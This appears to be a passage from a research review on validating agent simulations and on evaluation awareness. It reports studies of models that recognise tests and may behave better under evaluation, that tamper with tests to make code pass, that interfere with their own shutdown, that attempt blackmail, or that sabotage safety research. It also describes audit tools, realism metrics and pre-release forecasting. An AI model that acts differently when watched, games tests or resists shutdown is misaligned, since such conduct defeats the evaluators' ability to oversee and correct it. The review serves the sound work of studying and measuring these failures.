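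### Does simulation flatter the agent?

In both studies, the agent succeeded more often on average with simulated users than with real ones. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks with simulated success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, so the simulated average was exactly 50 per cent, about five points above the average with Americans. One study found success rates that were mostly too high and the other found errors in both directions, and this disagreement concerns the hardest tasks.

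Part of the pessimism about those tasks may come from how the researchers picked them. A task with a true success rate of 20 per cent will fail five times out of five in about a third of cases. Choosing tasks that failed every time therefore selects partly for bad luck, and results on those tasks would improve on a second attempt with any customer, human or simulated. Chance also affects another of the study's results. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty, which they took as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt. But with only five runs, a task with a true success rate of 60 per cent would change level about three times in four even with the same prompt.

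Luck is a poor explanation for the optimism about moderately difficult tasks, because a second set of simulated runs would be expected to move towards the average for all retail tasks, 68 per cent, and results with people were far below that. The evidence for optimism is therefore stronger than the evidence for pessimism, though each rests on three tasks. Zhou and colleagues used a steadier measure of difficulty, averaged over all their simulators, but their ECE uses absolute gaps, so it does not show the direction of error at each level of difficulty.

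Neither study measured real deployment, because the participants were paid to play a part. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62.2 per cent of the human failures and 40.0 per cent of the simulated ones. A participant who overlooks half of the brief causes a failure that a customer returning a real keyboard might not. Zhou and colleagues removed conversations in which a language model rated the participant's role-playing as poor. This avoids some of the error but may also exclude careless customers of the kind real shops serve. The gap between simulated and real customers could therefore be smaller or larger than either study suggests.

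Each study that compared simulated users with people also used only one agent. These comparisons show that success rates with simulated users do not exactly match those with people, but not whether simulated users would rank several agents correctly or whether a change that helps with simulated users also helps with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest an inexpensive test, which is to compare many agents in simulation, have people repeat a smaller set of tasks, and check whether the ranking stays the same.

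### A game economy with heavy tails

Some researchers have tested populations of language-model agents against the stylised facts of finance. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game that opened to the public in August 2025. Tens of thousands of agents work, study, eat, make goods and trade them, while human players set their goals and send them instructions. The researchers collected 555,402 five-minute price records for 23 goods, from apples to circuit boards.

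Fan and colleagues checked three of the regularities on Cont's list. Returns had heavy tails for all 23 goods, with a median excess kurtosis of 137. The autocorrelation of absolute returns from one interval to the next was positive for every good, with a median of 0.186, which indicates volatility clustering. Trading volume and the size of price changes were also positively correlated for every good, with a median correlation of 0.436. They conclude that the economy reproduces key stylised facts of real markets.

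This test is lenient. Each check only requires a number to be positive, without comparing it with a real market. The indicators leave out the autocorrelation of returns, a test the ABIDES traders failed. They also measure volatility clustering over only the first ten lags, although its slow decay is characteristic of real markets.

The game's pricing rule probably accounts for some of the success too. Agents trade with an automated market maker, a pool that holds I units of a good and C coins and keeps I × C constant. The price is C/I. If an agent buys 1 per cent of the units in the pool, the price is multiplied by 1/0.99², a rise of about 2 per cent, whatever the agent's reasons. Larger purchases move the price further under this rule, so some correlation between volume and volatility is almost inevitable.

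Heavy tails are easy to produce as well. If prices barely moved in nine intervals out of ten and their changes in the tenth followed a bell curve, the excess kurtosis would be about 27. Testing the same pool with random traders, like the zero-intelligence traders used to test market simulators, would show how much of the result depends on the language models.

Fan and colleagues are careful about this problem in another result. Among 11,856 employed characters, education and wealth had a rank correlation of 0.648. They point out that they built this link in, because the game's rules make better jobs depend on education. They treat only the way characters sorted themselves into jobs as emergent.

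### Thirty simulated months of a forum

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) makes a stricter comparison. It simulates the technology section of Voat, a forum similar to Reddit with a strongly right-wing user base. The agents ran on an uncensored model because ordinary chatbots write too politely to imitate an angry forum. Each agent had an age, education, political leaning, interests and level of toxicity, and chose between posting, commenting, reading, searching and sharing links. The agents had no memory of their own and saw at most three earlier items when replying in a thread.

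The researchers ran the simulation 30 times, for 30 days each, and compared the runs with 30 separate 30-day periods of the real forum. They had set the simulation's growth rates and activity levels using ten other samples from Voat.

| Statistic | Simulation | Voat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different users | 610 | 591 |
| New threads | 593 | 569 |
| Users active per day | 37.3 | 32.7 |
| Comments | 904 | 733 |
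| Share of new threads started by the top 1% of posters (median) | 5.1% | 30.4% |
| Pairs of users who interact repeatedly | 5.9% | 8.7% |
| Core users, as share of the main network | 19.6% | 5.1% |
| Average toxicity of opening posts, 0 to 1 | 0.116 | 0.031 |
| Average toxicity of all text, 0 to 1 | 0.143 | 0.119 |

For the first three rows, the 99 per cent confidence intervals of the simulated and real averages overlap. These are also the quantities most closely tied to the settings the researchers took from Voat. The simulation did much worse at reproducing how users interact with one another. The real forum had a small, dense core of very active users, while the simulated one had a large, loose core and few dominant posters. Tomašević and colleagues attribute this to agents without memory, limits on how much each agent could do, and a simplified news feed.

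Toxicity shows why conditional statistics matter. Simulated opening posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones, but simulated comments were less toxic than real comments. These errors partly cancelled, so the overall average was only about 20 per cent too high.

The number of users also varied less in the simulation than on the real forum. Its confidence interval is 30 users wide in the simulation and 172 wide on Voat. Both intervals come from 30 samples, so the number varied almost six times as much between periods on Voat as between simulated runs. The Voat periods cover a community that grew and shrank, while every simulated run used the same settings.

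Of the simulated topics, 99.6 per cent resembled some topic on Voat. Checking how many of Voat's topics appeared in the simulation would be a harder test, because each run produced about 24 topics and the sample from Voat had 140. Many real topics could therefore have been absent without lowering the score. The researchers had also given the agents links from Voat and matching interests.

### The average persona

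The shortage of dominant posters is an example of a wider problem. In *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that language models tend to act as an "average persona". Training rewards a model for predicting likely text, so the model favours common behaviour over unusual behaviour. Agents given different biographies may still act alike.

One of their examples is a game in which each player picks a number and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. People often choose 33, 50 or 66, and so did GPT-4. But many people also choose other numbers, which GPT-4 rarely did, so comparing only the most common choices would have suggested a good match.

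Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 influential simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen compared their results with real data or published findings, and all 14 checked averages. Nine checked variance, and seven of those found less variance than among people. None claimed to match human variance. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions whose answers depend heavily on differences between people, such as how opinions polarise, but only four of those checked both average and variance. The review is small and its selection favours prominent papers, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field.

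Low variance can also distort the relationships between variables. Argyle and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3, given the profiles of real survey respondents, reproduced many of the links between people's backgrounds, attitudes and votes. Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT's answers came close to the average opinions in a major American election survey but varied much less. Analyses of the simulated answers often led to different conclusions from analyses of the real ones, and sometimes to opposite ones.

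### Fluent explanations

People who judge a simulation by reading it may not notice any of this. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) use the term "fluency fallacy" for the failure to tell an agent's valid decisions from its invalid ones when it gives fluent reasons for both. A simulated customer might accept a refusal that almost no real customer would, and explain the decision so sensibly that a reviewer sees nothing wrong. The term is new, and they do not measure how often reviewers make this mistake, but they cite earlier work in which people overrated writing because it was confident and fluent.

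They also argue that language models make an old problem worse. Platt and Gebbie showed that very different traders can produce the same market statistics, but they could at least list their traders' parameters and vary them one at a time. The rules a language model follows are encoded in its weights and can't be listed and varied in the same way. Adding a realistic road network or exchange around the model does not help with this, and can make the agents' behaviour seem credible when nobody has tested it, which Taillandier and colleagues call "physics washing".

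One of their proposed checks resembles the use of random traders. Researchers would replace the language models with simple agents that make each choice as often as the models did but ignore one another. If the population still behaves the same way, the conversations between the original agents do not explain the result. The proposal has not been tried yet, but it would suit both the game economy and the forum.

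### Can the population be right when the individuals are wrong?

Tomašević and colleagues answer such criticism by arguing that a simulation need not copy particular people or posts. They ask for "operational validity", meaning that the simulated population should have realistic distributions and structure at a comparable scale. Market modellers apply the same standard, which has the advantage that other researchers can check whether a simulation meets it. Such a check found that the forum's core of users did not.

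Simulations with unrealistic individuals can still get population-level patterns right. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, agents with one simple preference about their neighbours sort themselves into separate districts. Wu and colleagues mention a version with language models that produced the same pattern, even though the agents were rather alike. They accept simulations with too little variance as evidence about the general form of a collective pattern, but advise caution about exact proportions and even more caution about why any one agent acted as it did.

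A few users do most of the posting on both the Voat forum and the simulation. The simulation therefore matches the general pattern, but it gets the amount wrong by a factor of six.

The defence only partly works for a furniture shop. The shop doesn't need a simulated copy of any particular customer, but its rate of wrongful refunds depends on proportions, often of unusual people, and language models have so far matched human populations least well on those proportions.

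## Can models and judges tell a test from real use?

Simulated customers are politer than real ones, and a language-model agent may detect the difference. If it identifies the conversation as a test, it may not behave as it would with a real customer. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test, therefore makes realism matter even in details irrelevant to the task. For example, if every order number in the shop's sandbox begins with a 9, an agent that associates such numbers with tests might apply the refund policy more strictly there.

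### Recognising a test and acting on it

Suppose the furniture shop's agent grants a wrongful refund in 1 per cent of sessions when it suspects a test and in 5 per cent when it does not. If it suspects a test in 80 per cent of sandbox sessions and 10 per cent of real ones, its overall rates are 1.8 per cent in the sandbox and 4.6 per cent in deployment. When nothing else differs, the gap is

F<sub>P</sub> − F<sub>Q</sub> = (s<sub>Q</sub> − s<sub>P</sub>) × (f<sub>0</sub> − f<sub>1</sub>).

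P is deployment, Q is the sandbox, F is the overall failure rate, and s is the share of sessions in which the agent suspects a test. The agent's failure rate is f<sub>1</sub> when it suspects a test and f<sub>0</sub> when it doesn't. In the example, the gap is 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028. The gap disappears if the agent suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion doesn't change its behaviour.

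Studies disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour. *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal activity that a model showed when it recognised a test. The share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Suppressing this activity may also disturb other parts of the model's reasoning, so the experiment doesn't prove that suspicion alone had kept the model from attempting blackmail.

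*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites two studies that edited the model's written reasoning instead. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often a model acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) mentions a related result in which compliance rates differed by more than 1 per cent between the two conditions compared for only five of 25 models. According to work cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently. A developer therefore can't assume that a finding about one model holds for another.

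The direction of the error is also uncertain. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is in a test, or badly because it infers that nothing in a simulation has consequences. Some evaluators already treat test awareness as a reason to withhold a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned the test too often for the results to be reliable.

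### Asking a model where a transcript came from

The simplest measure of awareness counts how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Developers often report this rate, which rose from 20 to 80 per cent over the training of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the measure misses any model that recognises a test without saying so. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a researcher describes removing every example that mentioned evaluation from an early stage of one training run, after which the mentions still increased.

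Li and colleagues collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models up to five questions about each, such as whether it seemed to come from a benchmark or from live deployment. They scored each transcript by the share of answers that called it a test. The models' ROC scores (the measure that LOB-Bench uses for its discriminator) ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

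Part of this success comes from the mix of transcripts. Chats make up 76 per cent of the tests but only 56 per cent of the real records, and the rest of both sets are agent sessions. A rule that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score 0.60 while ignoring their content. Subject matter explains some of the remaining difference, because many benchmarks ask questions that few users would. The scores show that today's benchmarks are easy to tell from public logs of real use, but not how well a model would spot a careful imitation of its own deployment.

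Judges' verdicts also depend on which model produced the real transcripts. Li and colleagues had six models judge whether real coding sessions from each of the six were tests. On average, the judges labelled sessions by Claude Opus 4.5 as tests 41 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a GPT model and 60 per cent for a Gemini model. The identity of the model in the session explained 11.25 per cent of the variance in scores. Regenerating the last few replies with a different model did not remove the effect. Comparing transcripts from different models is hard to avoid before a release, because the developer has test transcripts from the new model but deployment transcripts only from older ones.

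Even one model's answers depend on the question. Li and colleagues showed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work. The model almost never called them tests when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but did so more than 89 per cent of the time when asked where the interaction came from. It may have recognised that the tasks came from a benchmark and still judged them useful, and it is not clear which of these two judgements would affect its behaviour.

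### Petri

Much of the work on making tests realistic uses Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. It has three roles, each filled by a language model. The auditor follows a short brief, called a seed instruction, to create a situation for the target, which is the model under test. A judge then reads the transcript and scores it on qualities such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests.

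For the furniture shop, a seed might be used to test whether a returns agent will hide its own mistake from a customer. The auditor writes the agent's standing instructions (its system prompt), invents a tool for looking up orders and plays the customer. When the agent looks up an order, the auditor makes up the result. The auditor can also roll the conversation back and try another approach. Petri can therefore test situations for which nobody has built a sandbox, but there is no order database to keep the made-up results consistent. If the auditor gives a delivery date of 3 May and later 5 May, the agent has a clue that it is being tested.

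Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and has now handed its development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation software. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and triggers a rewrite of any it flags as implausible. The developers also revised the seeds by hand, adding concrete names and background so that the auditor had less to invent. On Claude models, the two changes together cut mentions of testing by a median of 47.3 per cent.

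As a side effect of the changes, several targets took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. The developers read the transcripts and found that the opportunity to misbehave now came later and amid more routine material, so some targets missed it. The drop therefore may not mean that the targets behaved better.

### The realism win rate

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, wanted a measure that would catch silent recognition. Ratings of single transcripts seemed unreliable, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes rated real sessions as tests and its ratings clustered around a few values. Their realism win rate, which builds on earlier work at the UK AI Security Institute, uses pairs:

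1. Run an audit and keep its transcript.
2. Show a language-model judge this transcript and one from real use, and tell it that one of the two is synthetic.
3. Have the judge reason about the pair and rank the two by realism.
4. Repeat with other real transcripts, and calculate the share of pairs in which the audit ranks higher.

An audit that wins 8 of 25 comparisons has a win rate of 32 per cent. If the judge were only guessing, the average win rate would be 50 per cent.

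Kissane and colleagues used the measure on five coding scenarios designed to reveal reward hacking, which here means tampering with tests instead of fixing the code. In each scenario, the user asked the agent to fix a bug without touching the tests, but correct code would always fail one of them. The researchers ran ten audits per scenario and compared them with 25 of Kissane's own Claude Code sessions. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge.

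The average win rate was 4.6 per cent with standard Petri and rose to 32.8 per cent when the researchers gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. In one scenario, with the library, the judge's reasons for correctly identifying an audit included a "too clean" transcript far less often, but contradictory tool results slightly more often, probably because a real codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

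Sonnet 4.5's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly in the more realistic audits, so its tendency to hack may not depend on whether it suspects a test. But the judge still identified the audit in two thirds of pairs, and Kissane and colleagues suggest a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain it is in deployment. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked slightly more in the more realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

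### A realistic setting for an unusual task

The same library left the win rate near zero for a scenario in which an agent can interfere with its own shutdown after learning that a newer model is about to replace it. Rewriting the seed in more detail raised the rate to 15.0 per cent, and then adding the library raised it only to 19.3 per cent. For these comparisons, Kissane and colleagues used a mixture of coding sessions and WildChat chats, some of them harmful or from vulnerable users.

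They also compared the real transcripts with one another. Harmful chats lost more often than ordinary ones, even though both were real. The fair target for an audit about a harmful request is therefore the win rate of real transcripts about similar requests, not 50 per cent. The size of the gap depends on the judge and was smaller with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. It separates two reasons a model may suspect it is being tested. Environment-driven awareness comes from flaws in the simulation, such as an implausible tool result. Task-driven awareness comes from the situation itself, which might look like a test even in a perfect environment.

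To isolate the effect of the environment, the researchers summarised the tasks in their colleagues' real Claude Code sessions and re-ran those tasks in a simulation that closely copied Claude Code's prompt and tools. Three Claude models were shown a real and a simulated transcript in random order and judged which was the test. Most did worse than chance, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. But when the simulated tasks were opportunities to sabotage safety research, every model chose the simulated transcript as the test more often than the real one. They often mentioned the high stakes in their reasoning.

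The near-chance result is encouraging, but it covers only ordinary coding tasks. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, whereas the simulated sessions shown to each judge were generated by that same judge model. Most judges were therefore partly comparing two different models, and Li and colleagues later showed that this difference can affect the answer.

Souly and colleagues doubt that task-driven awareness can be removed, but argue that tests can still represent the model's behaviour in deployment. If deployment contains the same mix of tasks, the model will be about as suspicious there, so s<sub>P</sub> equals s<sub>Q</sub> in the formula above. The mix can even differ if each kind of task arouses equal suspicion in both settings, because developers can then reweight the results by task. Equal suspicion is hard to check for rare, high-stakes tasks, though, because there may be no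 real transcripts to compare.

### Spending more computation on realism

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two further improvements to Petri. One is critique refinement. Before each of the auditor's moves reaches the target model, a separate copy of that model reads a draft and explains what makes it look like an audit. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target chooses the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts of each move and revised each draft twice, and the four winners competed in a knockout. Each move therefore took 12 drafts or revisions and 11 comparisons.

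The other technique, Dish, runs the target inside the harness that it would have in deployment. In a standard audit the auditor invents the tools, but the documentation for Meridian Labs' *Dish* explains that here the harness supplies its own prompt and tools, while the auditor acts as the user. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested critique refinement on 149 seeds of all kinds and Dish on 24 coding seeds, half of them rephrasings of the other half. The table gives the realism win rates in per cent:

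| Target and judge | All seeds, standard Petri | All seeds, critique refinement | Coding seeds, standard Petri | Coding seeds, Dish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | n/a | n/a | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Both techniques helped every model, but the gains from Dish were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining Dish with a version of critique refinement gave the highest rate for every target on the coding seeds, including 9 per cent for GPT-5.5.

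Each model judged audits of itself, and some models are better judges than others, so the rows do not rank the audits by realism. In a variant of the experiment, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked ordinary audits above real transcripts 66 per cent of the time, and refinement raised this to 83 per cent. A rate that high means the judge consistently mistakes audits for real transcripts, not that the audits are more realistic than the transcripts. Pushing the rate further above 50 per cent would not bring the audits closer to real use.

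Critique refinement also uses the target model as critic, selector and final judge. An audit could therefore score better with this judge without becoming more realistic in other ways, like a market simulator tuned on the same statistics later used to evaluate it. The targets' unprompted mentions of testing, scored by other models, are a partly independent check. These mentions fell for all four targets, though GPT-5.5 made few to begin with.

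As Ahlqvist and colleagues refined the auditor's moves to make them more realistic, the audits followed their seeds less closely. The adherence score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and by less for the others. The cause was GPT-5.5's advice, which took account of the test's purpose in about 9 per cent of critiques, compared with 49 per cent for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques instead, adherence recovered. The gains in realism persisted among audits that had stayed close to their seeds, so they did not come merely from abandoning the test.

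The score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash and fell for GPT-5.5. Refinement also made the situations longer, more gradual and less blunt, so the higher scores are not clear evidence that the first three models had behaved better because the earlier audits were less realistic. The two Claude models more often went along with a user who pushed back politely, and Sonnet 4.6 also more often accepted harmful requests that arrived within routine work. GPT-5.5's earlier score came largely from drastic steps such as emailing a regulator about documented wrongdoing, and the realistic audits rarely produced the combination of pressures that had prompted these steps.

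Ahlqvist and colleagues also mention a Google study of Gemini agents in which more realistic environments, with fewer nudges to misbehave, reduced measured sabotage to nearly zero. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of suspicion. That would require two tests that have the same task and pressures and differ only in cues the task doesn't depend on.

The researchers also repeated AISI's check on ordinary work. They began audits with the first message of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each audit with the original. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 as judges, no single technique reached a win rate of 20 per cent, so the judges identified the simulation more than four times in five. The set-ups differ, and comparing each audit with its original is a demanding test, but the near-chance result from the older models should not be taken as evidence about newer ones.

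### Continuing a real session

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, begin each audit with the opening of a real session from SWE-chat, the public collection of coding sessions, rather than an invented one. A language model finds a natural place to cut the session. The auditor receives everything before the cut and continues as the user for at most three exchanges, steering towards a chosen situation. In one of the three situations, the user only asks questions, and the judge checks whether the agent edits files anyway. The judge scores only what happens after the cut.

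Lim and Neo ran 900 of these audits, and measured the win rate of 90 against 30 other real sessions:

| Transcript | Realism win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Original real sessions | 0.43 |
| Continuation audits | 0.42 |
| Petri audits built from scratch | 0.29 |

Including the original sessions gives the measure a noise floor, so 0.42 can be compared with their score instead of with 0.50. The paired difference averages only 0.012 below the originals, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.040 below to 0.015 above. Cutting the transcripts to equal length had little effect. The targets raised the possibility of a test in only five of the 900 audits, compared with one of 100 untouched sessions.

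The continuations get much of this realism from the real sessions they extend. The judge read the real beginning of each session along with the few new exchanges, and 92 per cent of the variance in win rates was between source sessions. A simulator that takes its fundamental value from a historical price series has the same advantage. A stricter check would show the judge the real beginning and ask which of two endings was real. The comparison is also limited to ten source sessions and one fairly lenient judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which ranked even the audits built from scratch as more realistic 29 per cent of the time.

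Realism again made the audits less effective as tests, because in some runs the auditor continued the session so naturally that the target never had an opportunity to misbehave. The targets also inherited a history written by a Claude model, although none of them was a Claude model. The scan for evaluation awareness would not have caught a target that noticed only this mismatch.

### The order of the transcripts

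The win rate depends partly on the order in which the judge sees the transcripts, which has nothing to do with realism. In an experiment published in August 2026, researchers showed judges the same pairs of transcripts in both orders. They used ten audits, half about resisting shutdown and half about scheming, and ten real chats about technical work. Both judges favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the audit from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Claude Opus 4.5. In its written reasoning, Sonnet described the same transcript as a constructed evaluation when it came first and as genuine work when it came second.

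Showing every pair in both orders treats all transcripts alike, but it does not remove the bias from the average. Suppose the judge picks the second transcript automatically in a share b of pairs and decides the rest on content, where the audit wins a share w. The averaged win rate is then

W = b/2 + (1 − b)w,

and the difference between the two orders is b. With b at 0.40, an audit that never won on its merits would still have a rate of 20 per cent. On this simple model, position alone accounts for 15 to 22 points of Sonnet's averaged win rates, which were 28 to 45 per cent, and for most of Opus's 4.4 to 7 per cent.

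The share b varies even for the same judge. In balanced comparisons, a win rate of 4.6 per cent, like that of Kissane and colleagues' standard audits, means that b is at most 9 per cent, and their judge was also Sonnet 4.5. Position probably matters more when the judge is less certain. If so, making audits harder to recognise raises the win rate both directly and by increasing the position bias, and some of the rise to 32.8 per cent may come from that increased bias. The order effect also appeared when the researchers gave their auditor the same kind of library.

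They then had the same judges rate each transcript alone, from 0 to 10. No audit had a higher average rating than any real chat, so the ratings predicted a win rate of zero. Kissane and colleagues had compared pairs partly because single ratings seemed unreliable, but here only the single ratings separated the two groups perfectly. A judge comparing a pair sees everything it would see in either transcript alone, so an ideal judge would do at least as well with pairs. Sonnet's higher win rates must therefore come from weaknesses in how it compares transcripts, at least for these audits.

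A judge's accuracy, like any discriminator's, gives only a lower bound on the distance between test and deployment. When two methods disagree, the one that separates the transcripts better on new data gives the tighter bound. A developer who reported only the lower figure would be treating the judge's mistakes as evidence that the test is realistic. The experiment covered only two judges and 20 transcripts, so the size of the bias in other settings is uncertain.

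### Why a safe test differs from a dangerous deployment

All of these methods try to remove differences between tests and real use, but one difference is deliberate. A test of a system that nobody yet trusts must limit the harm the system can do, while a useful deployment must let the system affect the world, which gives it at least some ability to cause harm. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* addresses this problem. *Giving AIs safe motivations* uses the related term "dangerous inputs" for situations where an AI has a genuine option to go rogue.

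A model might behave well in tests in order to behave badly later. Tests are reassuring about such a model only if it cannot reliably tell them from deployment. But tests are safe and deployment is not, so the two always differ in some way, and a sufficiently capable model might find a sign of the difference. This also makes it hard to measure whether a model knows it is being tested. Researchers can validate such a measure only against the model's behaviour in real deployment, but they want the measurement before they allow that deployment. A "deployment" built for the experiment does not solve the problem, because it must also be safe, and a model that called it a test would be right.

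AISI's reply about task-driven suspicion does not answer this argument, because it depends on the model being equally suspicious in both settings. Another reply is that a difference may exist but be undetectable to a model of limited ability. *Bounding eval awareness* proposes using human experts to measure that limit. A trusted team, helped by AI tools, would explore test-like environments and environments with real tools and internet access, and try to tell them apart. The organisers would then train a classifier on labelled transcripts of these sessions to pick up textual patterns that people miss. If both the team and the classifier fail, a model of roughly human ability would probably fail too.

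The proposal has not been carried out, and it lists several weaknesses. Human experts are expensive, and they notice delays that a model cannot perceive, which makes the test stricter than necessary. More seriously, language models can infer a lot about a text's origin from small clues, and might use those inferences to decide where to look next. The classifier is used only after the humans have finished exploring, so the combination might underestimate what the model can detect. The method also offers no assurance about systems well beyond human ability.

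There are two easier approximations. A classifier that sees only the opening prompt takes little compute and can expose an obviously unrealistic test, but if it fails to, a model might still detect the test by exploring. An already released model can explore more safely than an untested one, though it will probably explore less thoroughly unless instructed to.

One commenter objected that average realism is the wrong quantity to bound. A model does not need to recognise most deployments if a few are unmistakably real, and a billion real sessions will include stranger ones than any team can examine. If the experts study 1,000 randomly chosen real sessions and find none that is unmistakably real, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of such sessions is about 0.3 per cent, or three million in a billion.

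## Do results from deployment-like tests predict what happens after release?

A test might give the wrong failure rate even if no judge can distinguish it from real use. Developers can check the rate directly by making a forecast from the test, releasing the model and counting failures. OpenAI has done this with a method called Deployment Simulation, introduced in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the full results.

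### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model. Cut each one after a user's message and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind of misbehaviour and calculate how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
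5. After release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

A recorded user cannot react to a new reply, and market replay has the same weakness. Deployment Simulation stops after one reply to avoid this problem, so it cannot show how a conversation with the new model would develop. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

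Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the versions that reason before answering. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, file attachments and the coding agent Codex, so the main results apply to ordinary chat.

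They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or harm to vulnerable users, such as harassment or reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine include inventing tool results, claiming that unfinished work is done, and mentioning a test in the model's private reasoning. GPT-5 graded the last reply in each real or simulated conversation.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact.

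### Does the simulation beat simpler forecasts?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler methods. The first uses challenging prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. OpenAI already reports results on these prompts when it releases a model, but they cover only nine of the 20 categories. The second assumes each rate will stay the same as for the previous model.

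Nine categories and three releases give 27 cases in which to predict whether a rate will rise or fall:

| Change in the real rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging prompts right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The simulation predicted large changes much better than the challenging prompts did, but its advantage comes from two categories. Three of the 13 large changes were in extremist content. No model had failed any challenging prompt on extremism, so that method predicted no change and was scored as wrong each time. The two methods disagreed on only two of the other ten changes, both involving help with violent crime, and the simulation was right both times. Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction of 84 per cent of large changes.

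To score the rates themselves, Williams and colleagues divide the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000 replies and the observed rate is 15, the error is 1.5 times. OpenAI reports that the median error was also 1.5 times.

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for three releases), the correlation between the logarithms of the forecast and observed rates is 0.91. This is limited evidence of the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are more than 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will have a high correlation. On the published GPT-5.4 rates alone, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that copies GPT-5.2's rates.

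The researchers had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates. They scored each forecast p with

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where K is the number of misbehaving replies among N, and a lower score is better. The hypothesis failed, with a p-value of 0.66. If neither method were better, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

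These are some of the GPT-5.4 results:

| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

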